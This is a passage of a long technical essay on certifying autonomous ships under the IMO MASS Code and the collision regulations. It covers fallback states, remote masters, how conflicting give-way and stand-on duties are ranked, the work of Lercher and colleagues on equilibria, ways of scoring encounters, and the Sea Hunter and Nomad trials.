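A ship that leaves its envelope and cannot reach a fallback state is in what the Code calls an unsafe state. The record attached to the ship's certificate lists the conditions for entering each fallback state and the response to each, so an examiner can compare the record with what the ship did. This is a full behavioural specification, but it mostly concerns the ship's own condition, which is easier to measure than an encounter. The owner still has to propose the limits. For example, the Code's model document suggests a traffic limit of 'no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles', with X to be filled in.

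An owner can also use the envelope to keep the software out of situations that call for judgement. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. An envelope that excluded channel entrances would have left a person to decide what the Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1 should do. This is probably the best part of the IMO's answer, because nobody has to settle what an ambiguous rule means where the software never applies it. But some ambiguous encounters, such as a ship closing from a relative bearing of 112 degrees, happen on the open sea. The software can hand these to a person only if it recognises that they are ambiguous.

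A fallback response can also conflict with the collision regulations. Suppose the container ship is the stand-on vessel and the other ship is still in sight when the fog alarm sounds. Slowing to five knots would then break the container ship's duty to keep its speed. The Code requires it both to obey the regulations and to enter the fallback state, but does not rank the two requirements. A designer could have the ship wait to slow down until the encounter is over, unless waiting would be more dangerous, and should write that priority into the fallback response.

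### The master ashore

Every ship under the Code has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times, whatever the software is doing. If nobody is aboard, the master may work from a remote operations centre ashore. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment, and each needs time to understand the situation before taking over. The Code sets no limit on how many ships one master may command, but adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the approval.

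The master must be able to intervene. The override has to be simple, independent of the system it controls and able to take effect immediately. Operators should also have "ample time" to understand a situation before they take control, the same undefined phrase that Rule 8 uses for avoiding action. Under Krasowski and Althoff's formula, a give-way vessel must have turned within 130 seconds of the start of a crossing encounter. An operator who needed two minutes to understand the radar picture would have ten seconds left to turn. The override is therefore useful only if the operator is warned early, and the designer has to decide how early.

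In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the international law scholar Shani Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in an advanced draft of the Code, which defines autonomous systems as working without human intervention but requires human oversight of them. She doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The two provisions can be compatible under supervised autonomy, where a person watches the software and can overrule it. But the adopted text also says that operators should always be able and prepared to take over, which leaves little room for planned full autonomy.

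Making a master responsible settles who answers for a decision, but not what the rule required. If the software treats a ship at 111 degrees as overtaking, a master who trusts it makes the same mistake, and one who overrules it may also be wrong. The arrangement works best when the master can see the situation better than the software can, but a master ashore sees mostly what the ship's own sensors send.

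The Code therefore also requires ships to keep their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the whole operation, including automated decisions, and to give it to investigators on request. These records can show more than the recorders on the Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1 did, because a log of the software's decisions can also reveal how it classified the other ship. Even with such a log, the judges would still have had to decide which classification was right.

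Software must also be "transparent and explainable" in all its decisions. A formal monitor can meet this requirement by recording which formula applied and which values made it true. Under the Code, the relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology. A language model's stated reasons may not be the real ones, so the approving authority has to decide whether such a model can meet that standard.

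The master also keeps the duty to help people in distress. While the Code was still in draft, MarineLink reported that the committee had decided uncrewed ships should be able to do this and must have a plan for it. Under the final text, people must be able to use the rescue equipment safely without a crew. The ship must also be able to shelter survivors until they reach a place of safety and let them talk to the centre ashore. The text does not explain how a ship without a crew would lift an unconscious person out of the water.

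### Five steps to approval

The administration of a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, approves the ship. The owner or builder agrees the criteria with that administration and then supplies evidence in five steps, some of which may run at the same time.

| Step | What the applicant supplies |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | A description of the ship and its operations, and a first risk assessment |
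| Preliminary design approval | A full risk assessment, the division of tasks between people and software, any departures from existing rules, and a test plan |
| Testing and simulation | Results, including the response to faults and unexpected inputs |
| Final approval | Final designs, and evidence that the ship meets the agreed criteria |
| Operation | A new assessment of the affected risks whenever the concept of operations changes |

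The basic test is whether the autonomous ship is as safe as a conventional one. Fraunhofer CML found breaches of the collision regulations in about 3% of the crewed-ship encounters it scored. By that standard, about 100 encounters without a breach would be fairly good evidence that an autonomous ship does no worse, because a ship with a 3% breach rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 100 encounters without a breach (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). This assumes that the encounters are independent and as difficult as the ones Fraunhofer CML scored.

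Collisions are much rarer. If crewed ships collided once in 100,000 encounters, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same calculation would require about 300,000 encounters without a collision. No ship could complete that many before approval, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation. IMO recommends simulation before the first full-scale test but does not accept it as a replacement for one. Sea trials can check whether the simulator is realistic, but there are too few of them to measure the collision rate directly.

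### The timetable, and the unchanged collision regulations

According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), three IMO committees began "regulatory scoping exercises" in 2018 to determine how to deal with autonomous ships under the treaties they oversee. The Code that followed supplements those treaties and leaves the collision regulations unchanged.

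No amendment to the collision regulations appears to be on the way. The road map for a mandatory code provides for a new chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, but mentions no change to those regulations. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records many proposals on autonomous ships, but none to amend the regulations. For example, the road map does not include Porathe's purple masthead light. It also does not include a ruling on whether a camera image counts as sight, so that question is still left to courts and national authorities.

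One reason to be cautious about amending the rules is that a change made for software would also bind fishermen and yachtsmen. IMO could avoid this by publishing separate guidance on how autonomous ships should interpret the existing wording.

The next stage is an "experience-building phase", in which states report how the Code works in practice. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss how to run this phase. The committee next meets from 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of 5 December it had not yet decided anything. The committee plans to set up the working group again to draft a framework, a reporting form and the specifications for a shared data store. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the invitation to the meeting, also lists the treaty amendments due for adoption, which concern SOLAS, ships that carry or burn gas, and access for inspections.

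According to IMO (2026), work on the mandatory code should begin in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group accepted that the date was ambitious but kept it for now. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian classification society DNV, adds that the committee can adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. If it does, the binding text may rest on little more evidence than the present code.

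### Whether each state should interpret the words for itself

Critics can object that general goals only pass the ambiguity on to each flag state. Suppose two autonomous ships are crossing and will pass 0.4 nautical miles apart. The give-way vessel's flag state has approved a collision-risk threshold of 0.3 miles, so its software detects no risk and carries on. The stand-on vessel's flag state has approved 0.5 miles, so its software waits for the other ship to turn and eventually classifies it as failing to act. Each ship has behaved as its certificate allows. An owner could also register a ship wherever the administration accepts the weakest evidence.

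Talbot shares part of this concern. He expects the industry to fragment if every operator, supplier, classification society and regulator interprets the Code in its own way. He proposes a common engineering interpretation that traces each requirement to the evidence needed to satisfy it. But he thinks a goal-based code should leave the open questions to engineers and regulators, so he does not count them against the Code.

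Defenders of the Code can reply that nobody yet knows which numbers are right. If IMO had copied Waltz and Okhrin's categories or Krasowski and Althoff's into a treaty, every ship would have the same gap between head-on and crossing encounters, and states would have to negotiate to remove it. Numbers in treaties can also last a long time, as the 112.5-degree line has.

That line also shows the limits of the reply. It is somewhat arbitrary, but it works because both ships use it. When deciding which ship must give way, using the same number matters more than finding the best one, and ordinary two-ship encounters are common enough to justify a shared number. Ships don't need to share a fallback state, since one can wait at anchor and another can return to port, provided that each is safe. IMO could therefore leave most of the Code general and publish default values for recognising a risk of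 collision and classifying a two-ship encounter. Publishing them as guidance would let it revise the values without amending a treaty. The values would not bind crewed ships, so an autonomous ship would still have to allow for officers who judge the encounter differently.

The experience-building phase could supply better numbers, but only if the reporting form includes them. If states report each ship's thresholds along with its close encounters, researchers can compare how different thresholds perform. If states report only that a ship complied with the regulations, each report will depend on how that state interprets them.

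### What navies use instead

The Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The collision regulations do apply to them, so a navy has the same duties at sea as a merchant shipowner but no international procedure for showing that its software can perform them. For a warship, the navy or a defence safety authority has to do the flag administration's work. The US Navy, for example, certifies a vessel and its crew as qualified before they deploy in international waters. For an uncrewed vessel, evidence about the software and the people ashore has to replace evidence about the crew's competence. The government that owns the vessel also decides whether that evidence is sufficient, which makes independent examination more important.

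Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, can provide some of that independence. In 2025, the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) gave full classification to the Saildrone Surveyor, a 20-metre uncrewed vessel. Seapower's *American Bureau of Shipping Issues Full Class for Saildrone Surveyor* reported that no other uncrewed vessel had received this from any society. ABS used its rules for light warships, patrol craft and fast naval vessels, and the Surveyor's class notation includes "Naval Craft, AUTONOMOUS".

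ABS has since written requirements specifically for uncrewed vessels. They apply to commercial and government vessels under 500 gross tons that normally operate with nobody aboard, according to *ABS Rolls Out Classification Requirements for Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Schuler, 2 December 2026). Owners of vessels under 24 metres may choose independent third-party certification instead of classification. The requirements cover the hull, machinery, autonomous and remote-control functions, and safe fallback arrangements. They are goal-based, so a navy that uses them will probably still have to choose its own thresholds for the collision regulations.

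A navy could voluntarily adopt much of the MASS Code, including the envelope, the test plan and the decision log, but it would have to change some provisions. Investigators could not have every log on request, because the logs would reveal what the vessel's sensors can detect. The person responsible would be a naval officer, which also affects whether the vessel is legally a warship.

The provisions on lost communications need the most care. Under the Code, a ship that loses contact after a security incident should enter a fallback state and stay there until it has a secure link again. If the fallback is to stop and wait, an enemy could halt a patrol by jamming its radio, so a navy would probably choose a fallback that keeps the vessel moving towards a safe area. The vessel would then have to apply the collision regulations by itself for hours, with no master able to overrule it.

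## Which duty yields when several vessels meet

A vessel steering itself without a link may meet two ships at once. Suppose it is heading north at 12 knots in clear weather. A ship making 18 knots is overtaking it, so the vessel must keep its course and speed. Another ship, heading west at 12 knots, is crossing from starboard on a collision course, so the vessel must also keep out of that ship's way by turning to starboard or slowing down. Either action breaks its duty to the overtaking ship, while keeping its course and speed breaks its duty to the crossing ship. The steering rules assign duties between pairs of vessels and do not rank one pair above another. Rule 2 puts avoiding a collision first, but there may be several ways to avoid one, each of which breaks a different rule.

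A court might not accept the presence of a third ship as an excuse. Before dawn on 14 December 2002, in thick fog north of Dunkirk, the container ship Kariba was heading west at 16 knots. The car carrier Tricolor was overtaking half a mile away on the Kariba's starboard quarter, and the bulk carrier Clary was approaching from port. Austin recounts in *The Tricolor/Kariba/Clary Incident* that the Kariba's officers expected the Clary to turn and pass behind them. When they saw no change, they turned to starboard in steps and hit the Tricolor, which sank with more than 2,800 cars aboard. The Kariba's side pleaded the special circumstances of Rule 2, but the trial court replied that it was "not at all unusual" for three ships to pass a junction of traffic lanes together.

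In *Otal Investments, Ltd. v. M.V. Clary* (2007), the Second Circuit, an American appeals court, upheld that point but found all three ships at fault. The trial court then assigned 63% of the liability to the Kariba, 20% to the Clary and 17% to the Tricolor, as the Second Circuit later recorded. The Tricolor's faults included choosing to overtake when its officers knew that the Kariba was on a collision course with the Clary. A specification can apply this finding by forbidding an uncrewed vessel to start overtaking a ship that may soon have to manoeuvre for another. That rule does not help the vessel in front, which cannot control whether another ship overtakes it.

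### Four answers to one case

Many collision-avoidance programs score each possible manoeuvre for how badly it breaks each duty, multiply the scores by weights, add the results and choose the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The scores below are invented and run from 0 for full compliance to 10 for ignoring the duty. None of the manoeuvres leads to a collision. The give-way weight is always 1, and the last three columns give the totals for different stand-on weights.

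| Manoeuvre | Give-way breach | Stand-on breach | Weight 0.7 | Weight 1 | Weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Turn 15° to starboard | 4 | 3 | 6.1 | **7** | 11.5 |
| Turn 40° to starboard | 0 | 8 | **5.6** | 8 | 20 |
| Turn 15° to port | 10 | 3 | 12.1 | 13 | 17.5 |

With a stand-on weight of 0.7, the vessel makes the large turn and breaks only its stand-on duty. With a weight of 2.5, it holds its course and breaks only its duty to give way. With equal weights, it makes a small turn that breaks both duties and that the other ships may not notice. The manoeuvre changes at weights of 0.8 and 2, and the regulations give no reason to choose a weight above or below either value. An engineer who adjusted the weight to fix another encounter could unknowingly change which rule the vessel breaks in this one.

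*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (Paine, Long and colleagues, 2026) states that the best weights for combining a vessel's objectives are hard to find in complex situations, and that the combined result sometimes gives safety too little priority. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the weight on following the planned path had to fall as another ship became more dangerous, because otherwise the learning program avoided ships near its path less firmly.

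A full ranking of duties needs no weights. The program compares manoeuvres on the most important duty and uses the next one only to break ties. If giving way ranks first, the vessel makes the 40-degree turn, and if standing on ranks first, it holds its course. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Lee, Peters and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) extends this to several parties, each with its own ranking, such as drivers at a busy intersection. These problems take a lot of computing, and *Approximate solutions to games of ordered preference* (2025) offers a faster method that re-solves them over short stretches of time. A full ranking is predictable, but a regulator has to rank every pair of duties, including pairs that the states that wrote the regulations never ranked.

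A partial order ranks duties only where there is a view on which should take priority. The idea comes from work on self-driving cars. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) assumes that a vehicle must sometimes break a rule for a greater cause, so a specification should cover what to do then. Leaving two duties unranked is different from ranking them equally. If they are unranked, a smaller breach of one cannot make up for a larger breach of the other. Weighted methods allow this trade-off because they treat the rules as equally important, according to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026).

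If giving way and standing on are unranked, the vessel may not turn to port, because holding its course is no worse for the crossing ship and better for the overtaking one. The other three manoeuvres remain permitted, so this partial order does not settle which duty should yield. One of the three is the 15-degree turn, which is not the best choice under either full ranking, so an engineer should probably add Rule 8's requirement that a manoeuvre be noticeable as a further duty.

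The remaining option is to respond to whichever conflict the software detects first, as the simulated ships do in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues, 2025). This takes little computation and is easy to explain, but it makes the legal outcome depend on timing. If the software counts a conflict from seven minutes before a possible collision, the vessel holds its course when the overtaking ship reaches that limit 20 seconds before the crossing ship, and turns when the crossing ship is first by 20 seconds. Overtaking is also slow. A ship that is 6 knots faster takes about 12 minutes to get from 0.7 miles astern to half a mile ahead, so a vessel that waited for it to finish would still be holding its course when the crossing ship arrived.

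Krasowski and colleagues showed six ships running their model avoiding one another, but the ships had formed three separate pairs, so this barely tested conflicting duties. In 2,000 critical two-ship encounters, no ships collided when both ran the model. When the other ship did not react, a container ship running the model collided in 2.8% of encounters and a tanker in 4.1%. The ship running the model was the stand-on vessel in every collision, because the model has no emergency rule.

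### From a ranking of duties to a plan for every ship

Lercher and colleagues published the most developed version of the partial order in October 2026. Their software gives a vessel three numbers for each other ship, one each for collision, giving way and standing on. Each number is zero if the vessel complies and negative if it does not. The collision number is minus the highest relative speed of the two vessels while they are within collision distance, so a fast impact counts as worse than a slow one. The give-way and stand-on numbers measure how far the vessel falls short of Krasowski and Althoff's formulas. A vessel gains nothing by complying by a wider margin, so it is free to pursue its own aims once it has met its duties.

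A guideline then ranks types of duty. Avoiding collisions ranks above giving way and standing on, which are unranked against each other. The guideline mentions no particular ships, so a regulator can write it once. For any scene, the software labels each number with its type and applies the ranking of types to the numbers. In the example, the vessel has six numbers, two of each type. Numbers of the same type are unranked against each other, so a collision with the crossing ship is neither better nor worse than one with the overtaking ship.

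The software treats a new outcome as at least as good as the old one if, for every number on which the new outcome is worse, it is better on some higher-ranked number. If holding course would lead to a collision and turning would not, turning is better, however badly it breaks the stand-on duty. If both are free of collisions, neither is better.

The best track for one vessel depends on what the others do, so Lercher and colleagues treat the encounter as a game. An equilibrium is a set of tracks, one for each vessel, in which no vessel could do better by changing only its own track. When each vessel's outcomes are judged only by its legal duties, every vessel in an equilibrium breaks the rules as little as it can, given what the others are doing. The researchers call such an outcome legal. Their test is narrower than a court's, which also considers what each crew could see at the time.

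Owners and regulators may refine the ranking by ordering a pair of unranked duties, combining two unranked duties into one score, or adding private aims, such as a short route, below all the legal duties. The researchers prove that none of these changes can create a new equilibrium. A set of tracks fails to be an equilibrium when some vessel has an alternative it strictly prefers. A refinement keeps every existing strict preference and may add more, so a set of tracks that failed before still fails, and one that passed may now fail. In the table of manoeuvres, ranking giving way above standing on removes two of the three remaining options and never brings back the turn to port. Changing a weight, by contrast, can bring in a manoeuvre that the program had rejected.

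Simulations confirmed this. Three power-driven vessels met in a triangle, where each had to give way to one of the others and stand on for the other. The legal duties alone allowed 102 equilibria. Adding a preference for short, quick routes left 17. When one vessel ranked giving way above standing on, 11 remained, and when another had the opposite ranking, 6 did. In a version with a fishing vessel, adding Rule 18's ranking of vessel types reduced the legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In the 42 eliminated, a power-driven vessel failed to give way to the fishing vessel. The proof does not guarantee that any equilibrium survives, so a regulator could in principle keep refining until none is left.

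### Agreeing on a plan without revealing private aims

When there are several equilibria, the vessels have to settle on the same one. Mariners usually do this by radio, two ships at a time. *"Nordlake" v "Seaeagle"* (Teare, 2015) describes a case in which ships made several agreements in pairs but had no plan that covered them all. On 30 January 2011, the container ship Nordlake was leaving Mumbai as a group of Indian warships came in. Its pilot agreed with one warship to pass starboard side to starboard side, and asked it to tell the rest. Another warship, the Godavari, first asked to pass on that side and then, when the pilot protested, agreed to the opposite. The Nordlake and an incoming container ship, the Seaeagle, exchanged contradictory messages and narrowly missed each other. The Nordlake then hit the warship Vindhyagiri, which sank at its berth the next day.

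Lercher and colleagues have the vessels exchange complete plans, each of which gives a track for every vessel. In their method, called belief play, each vessel knows which tracks are open to the others but not their private aims. It therefore computes the equilibria using its own true aims and assuming that the others aim only to obey the law, then broadcasts these equilibria as proposed plans. The vessels keep only the plans that all of them proposed. These are exactly the true equilibria, because each vessel leaves out any plan it would abandon itself, and its assumption about the others never excludes a plan they would accept. If the vessels run out of time before their lists overlap, they can still use any proposed plan and remain legal.

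In the other method, the vessels pass round a single plan. Each replaces its own track with the best response to the other tracks, until no vessel changes its track. This requires no knowledge of the other vessels' possible tracks, but it may settle on a poor equilibrium, and nobody has proved that it always settles. In the four encounters tested, it settled in about three rounds. Repeating it from different starting plans gave more chances of finding the best equilibrium.

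| Encounter | Messages, belief play | Messages, one plan passed round (average) | Starts that found the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, three vessels | 159 | 11.4 | 5 |
| Crossing and overtaking, three vessels | 22 | 11.4 | 10 |
| Vessels of different types, four vessels | 124 | 17.6 | 10 |
| Gauntlet, four vessels | 271 | 16.8 | Not found in 20 |

Repeated starts use up much of the saving. Ten starts in the crossing and overtaking encounter would take about 114 messages, compared with 22 for belief play. A navy should also be careful about the claim of privacy, because a listener who collected 20 or 30 of a patrol vessel's preferred tracks could probably guess where it was going, even though the vessels never send their aims.

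A public score then ranks the equilibria, first by collisions and then by the sum of give-way and stand-on breaches, with each type scaled by its typical size in that encounter. So a weighted sum still determines which duty yields where the guideline does not settle the matter, though it does less harm here because it can choose only among legal outcomes. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, the best-scoring of the five equilibria was one in which the overtaken vessel met its duty to give way and broke its duty to stand on. If a regulator adopted the guideline but left the score to engineers, the engineers would still be deciding which duty yields.

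### What the audits established

None of the plans chosen in the seven encounters of Lercher and colleagues led to a collision, but five of them broke rules.

| Encounter | Vessels | Stand-on breaches | Give-way breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing, one vessel fishing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Triangle, one vessel fishing | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 0 |
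| Vessels of different types | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Gauntlet | 4 | 1 | 1 |

For each breach, the software held the other vessels' tracks fixed and tried every alternative open to the vessel that broke the rule. At least one alternative always complied with that rule, but the software classed all 13 breaches as forced because every alternative that did better on the broken rule did worse on a higher-ranked or unranked duty. In the triangle, for example, all three vessels turned to starboard and so broke their stand-on duties. Each had only two alternatives that would have met that duty, and with either one it would have done worse at giving way.

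This helps an examiner tell a needless breach from one that had a legal reason. But when two duties are unranked, breaking either may result in the same "forced" certificate, so the audit does not establish that the vessel broke the right one. One of the breaches classed as forced was a failure to give way to a fishing vessel.

The researchers also looked for defectors, meaning vessels that ignore the law when they could have obeyed it. In four runs, one vessel went straight for its goal at full speed while the others responded legally. An examiner can test for defection by checking whether the suspect's track was a legal best response to the other tracks, without knowing any vessel's private aims. The test identified the defector in three runs. In the fourth, the supposed defector was the stand-on vessel towards both of the others, so the law required it to go straight ahead. The paper's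 abstract reports success in all tested cases, which is fair only if that vessel does not count as a defector. The vessel had still pushed the others towards the outcome it preferred, and the researchers acknowledge that their method does not prevent this.

### How far the assumptions hold for a navy

Each vessel in these simulations chose from a fixed list of tracks. In the crossing and overtaking encounter, the three vessels had 36, 4 and 90 tracks, or 12,960 combinations, and the software checked them all. A longer list might include a track that avoids a breach the audit classed as forced. But the number of combinations grows very quickly, and six vessels with 41 tracks each would have about 4.75 billion. Each vessel also committed to a complete track before the encounter began. At sea it would have to plan again whenever another ship did something unexpected, and the researchers do not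 yet have a method fast enough for real vessels.

They also assume good visibility. In fog, Rule 19 replaces the give-way and stand-on roles, and the dilemma changes. The American courts faulted the Kariba for turning towards a ship on its quarter and for failing to slow down when no stand-on duty required it to keep its speed. The software therefore has to recognise when visibility is too poor for the guideline to apply.

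Both methods of agreeing on a plan require the vessels to communicate and to obey the law. A vessel patrolling under radio silence cannot take part, though for now it loses little because merchant ships do not run this software. It can still use the ranking by itself, predicting the tracks of nearby ships and choosing a manoeuvre that breaks the rules as little as possible if its predictions are right. An examiner could later repeat the audit with the ships' actual tracks to distinguish a bad choice from a bad prediction.

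Where the guideline does not specify which duty yields, the navy would still have to decide. Lercher and colleagues note that many existing systems put giving way above standing on. There is a reasonable case for this in the example, because the crossing ship is closing at 17 knots and its crew expects the vessel to act, while the overtaking ship is closing at 6 knots, has more time to respond and must keep clear anyway. A navy can adopt this ranking for its own vessels without outside approval because, as a refinement, it only selects among outcomes that the guideline already allows. Avoiding collisions would still come first, so the vessel would not turn, as the Kariba did, into an overtaking ship close on its starboard quarter. It could slow down instead.

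Paine and colleagues offer a filter for ships that do not cooperate. It sits between the steering software and the rudder, needs no messages between vessels, and allows for the worst possible move by every other vessel. The filter uses the quantity h = d² − r², where d is the distance to the other vessel and r is a safety radius. It changes each command as little as possible while keeping h from falling faster than a set rate, which in their tests was the current value of h per second. With a radius of 15 metres, this limit allows two small craft to close at up to 11 metres per second when they are 30 metres apart, at only about 1 metre per second at 16 metres, and not at all at 15.

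The researchers simulated small craft crossing a 64-metre circle at the same time, and counted 100,000 encounters for each method. With software based on the collision regulations alone, there were 34 collisions and 929 near misses. With the filter alone, there were no collisions and 174 near misses, but the craft travelled 25% further than they would have with no traffic. With both, there were no collisions and 13 near misses, and the craft travelled 5.4% further. In trials on the water, three uncrewed craft with the filter also avoided a crewed boat whose driver sometimes deliberately ignored the regulations. These were slow craft at very short range, so the results are weak evidence about ships. They suggest, however, that a vessel should keep following the rules even when it has a filter, because following them resolves most encounters before the filter has to act.

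The filter does not identify which duty it is breaking, so the vessel should log every command that the filter changes. The filter's guarantee holds only if the vessel knows where the other vessels are and how fast they can move, and can move out of the way at least as fast as they can approach. A 12-knot patrol vessel cannot meet the speed condition against a 40-knot boat whose driver is trying to hit it.

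## What trials and collisions at sea show

Paine and colleagues could count 100,000 encounters because a computer generated them. A trial at sea may yield only two or three a day, and someone then has to judge whether the vessel obeyed the rules in each one. If those judgements are poor, a vessel can pass the test and still confuse or endanger the ships around it.

### Scoring an encounter

Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance* that many researchers had claimed their software complied with the collision regulations without defining compliance. They proposed two scores, each from 0 to 100%, which an examiner calculates from the vessels' tracks. The safety score depends on the distance at the closest point of approach. It can also account for where each vessel is pointing, because crossing close ahead of a ship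 is more dangerous than passing the same distance behind it. The protocol score measures compliance with whichever rule applied, and each kind of breach reduces it.

A give-way vessel loses marks for acting late. The deduction is

M × (distance at detection − distance at the turn) / distance at detection,

where M is a maximum that the examiner chooses. If M is 40%, a vessel that detects a ship at 6 nautical miles and turns at 3 loses 20%.

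A vessel can also lose marks for a turn too small to notice. The penalty is 50% × (30 − turn in degrees) / 30 and reaches zero at 30 degrees, which mariners commonly treat as the minimum, though some case law requires 35. A similar formula covers slowing down, with no penalty if the vessel loses at least half its speed. Turning or slowing down can be enough on its own, so the published algorithm deducts marks only if both penalties are at least 30%.

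These formulas apply to the patrol's morning encounter, in which a merchant ship 6 miles away would pass at 0.35 miles. Suppose the examiner gives a safety score of 100% for passing at 1 mile or more, 60% at half a mile and 20% at a tenth of a mile, with straight lines between these points. The uncrewed vessel keeps its speed and either holds its course or turns to starboard at once.

| Action | Passing distance (nautical miles) | Safety score | Score for noticeable action |
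|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 0.35 | 45% | 25% |
| Turn 12° | 0.98 | 98% | 35% |
| Turn 13° | 1.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Turn 30° | 1.90 | 100% | 100% |

Turning 13 degrees instead of 12 raises the last score from 35% to 100%, because the penalty for a small turn falls just below 30%. The officer on the merchant ship would hardly see the difference, and might not notice either turn from 6 miles away. He could reasonably conclude that the uncrewed vessel was ignoring him. A program that learned to maximise these scores while keeping its detour short would probably settle on 13 degrees.

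A vessel that turns in small steps can also score well while confusing other mariners. The formula uses the total change of course, so four turns of 10 degrees count as much as one turn of 40. Woerner and colleagues write that examiners should penalise a series of small turns, but the formula has no such penalty. The judge in *The Contship Success* considered steps of 10 degrees too small.

An examiner can fix both faults by removing the 30% allowance and scoring each turn separately. A disagreement about which rule applies is harder to fix. By default, Woerner and colleagues treat two vessels as head-on if each sees the other within 13 degrees of its bow, while Krasowski and Althoff use 5 degrees. Suppose two ships of equal speed are on a collision course, and the uncrewed vessel sees the other 8 degrees to port. Under Krasowski and Althoff's formulas, the uncrewed vessel is the stand-on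 vessel and must hold its course. Under the default scoring, both ships must turn to starboard, so a vessel formally proven to comply with those formulas could fail the test for holding its course.

Woerner and colleagues accept that the scores depend largely on the examiner's settings, and they leave the pass mark to the certifying authority. They also want examiners to adjust the settings for case law and local custom. That makes sense for a vessel that stays in one port, but a naval vessel might pass in one country's waters and fail in another's without any change to its software.

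### Searching for the worst encounters

*Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) argues that formal verification is poorly suited to systems as complex as autonomous vessels. It favours large numbers of simulations, which need automatic scoring because no panel of mariners could watch them all.

Even a computer cannot test every possible encounter between ships. An encounter with one other ship depends on at least that ship's bearing, distance, course and speed, and on when it turns, if it does. Twenty values for each of these five quantities make 3.2 million combinations. Adding a second ship raises the total to about 10 trillion.

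Testers can instead use a search program that varies the other ship's movements to lower the tested vessel's score. When Müller and colleagues did this, their conventionally trained program obeyed the give-way rules less than half as often in the encounters the search found as in random ones.

A search can find only the faults that the score measures. If a 13-degree turn gets full marks, the search will count it as a success. The simulated ships also have to behave realistically. Some simulators keep every other ship on a constant course and speed, so they never produce an encounter like the one between the ferry and the bulk carrier in the English Channel.

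### The Sea Hunter tests

The uncrewed ship Sea Hunter began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. While the ship was under construction, the contractor Leidos tested its steering software on a workboat. Cargo Business News (2014) reported about 26,000 simulation runs, followed by 42 days at sea that included 101 scenarios. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot Ship Moves Through System Tests* gives a lower figure, 22,000 laboratory scenarios, and says that officers qualified to stand watch at sea devised them. According to Leidos, the tests covered meeting, crossing and overtaking, with one other vessel in each encounter.

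Leidos reported the results itself. The software changed course and speed to keep the workboat more than 1 kilometre from the other vessel. That is about half a nautical mile, half the distance the Nautical Institute advises for restricted waters. The margin is respectable for a workboat, but it measures safety more than compliance. A stand-on vessel that broke Rule 17 by turning away from every ship it met would also keep its distance.

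Fraunhofer CML's figures for crewed ships suggest a standard of about 100 encounters without a breach. The workboat would just meet it if it obeyed the rules in all 101 scenarios, but the comparison is rough because Leidos chose the encounters and no third ship complicated them. The trials produced only about 2.4 encounters a day. Testing for a collision rate of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 encounters, which would take about 340 years at that pace.

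Touchton (2016), Leidos's chief autonomy scientist, said in *Developing and Evaluating Safe Navigation of Autonomous Ships at Sea* that an autonomous ship should go beyond keeping clear of other vessels and avoid manoeuvres that would surprise or alarm nearby crews. A ship's track alone is weak evidence of whether it meets this standard. An examiner could put officers on the other vessel without telling them whether the approaching vessel had a crew, and ask them every minute what they thought it was about to do.

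### Voyages among ordinary traffic

On a longer voyage, testers no longer choose which vessels the boat encounters. The Sea Hunter software also steered a workboat for 35 nautical miles along the Gulf Intracoastal Waterway, a sheltered channel behind the American coast. Leidos reported that the software worked as designed and controlled the boat alone, using a chart and commercial radars.

US Navy prototypes have gone much further. In 2021, the US Defense Department announced that the uncrewed ship Nomad had sailed 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf coast to California by way of the Panama Canal, 98% of it in autonomous mode. The voyage is good evidence that the ship's machinery and software can keep running for weeks, but much weaker evidence that it can follow the collision regulations, because a ship can cross hundreds of miles of open sea without having to give way. The remaining 2% is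 about 88 nautical miles, enough to include most of the difficult encounters if people took over whenever traffic became heavy. The number of takeovers per encounter would be more informative than the share of the distance sailed autonomously.

Academic trials have been smaller, but their methods are easier to inspect. Meyers, McCord and colleagues sent a small craft 3.4 nautical miles along the Charles River in Boston, where it met other boats at close quarters. They judged the encounters themselves and read the regulations as requiring boats to overtake on the right, so they would have counted a lawful pass on the left as a breach.

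Their tracking software also relied on local conditions. The radar took 2.5 seconds per sweep, and the software assumed that no boat on the river would travel more than 25 metres in that time. A boat making 40 knots would travel about 51 metres, so the software would treat it as a new vessel on every sweep and could not work out its course. The researchers note that the limit is easy to raise for other waters, but a navy that adopted the software would have to know about it.

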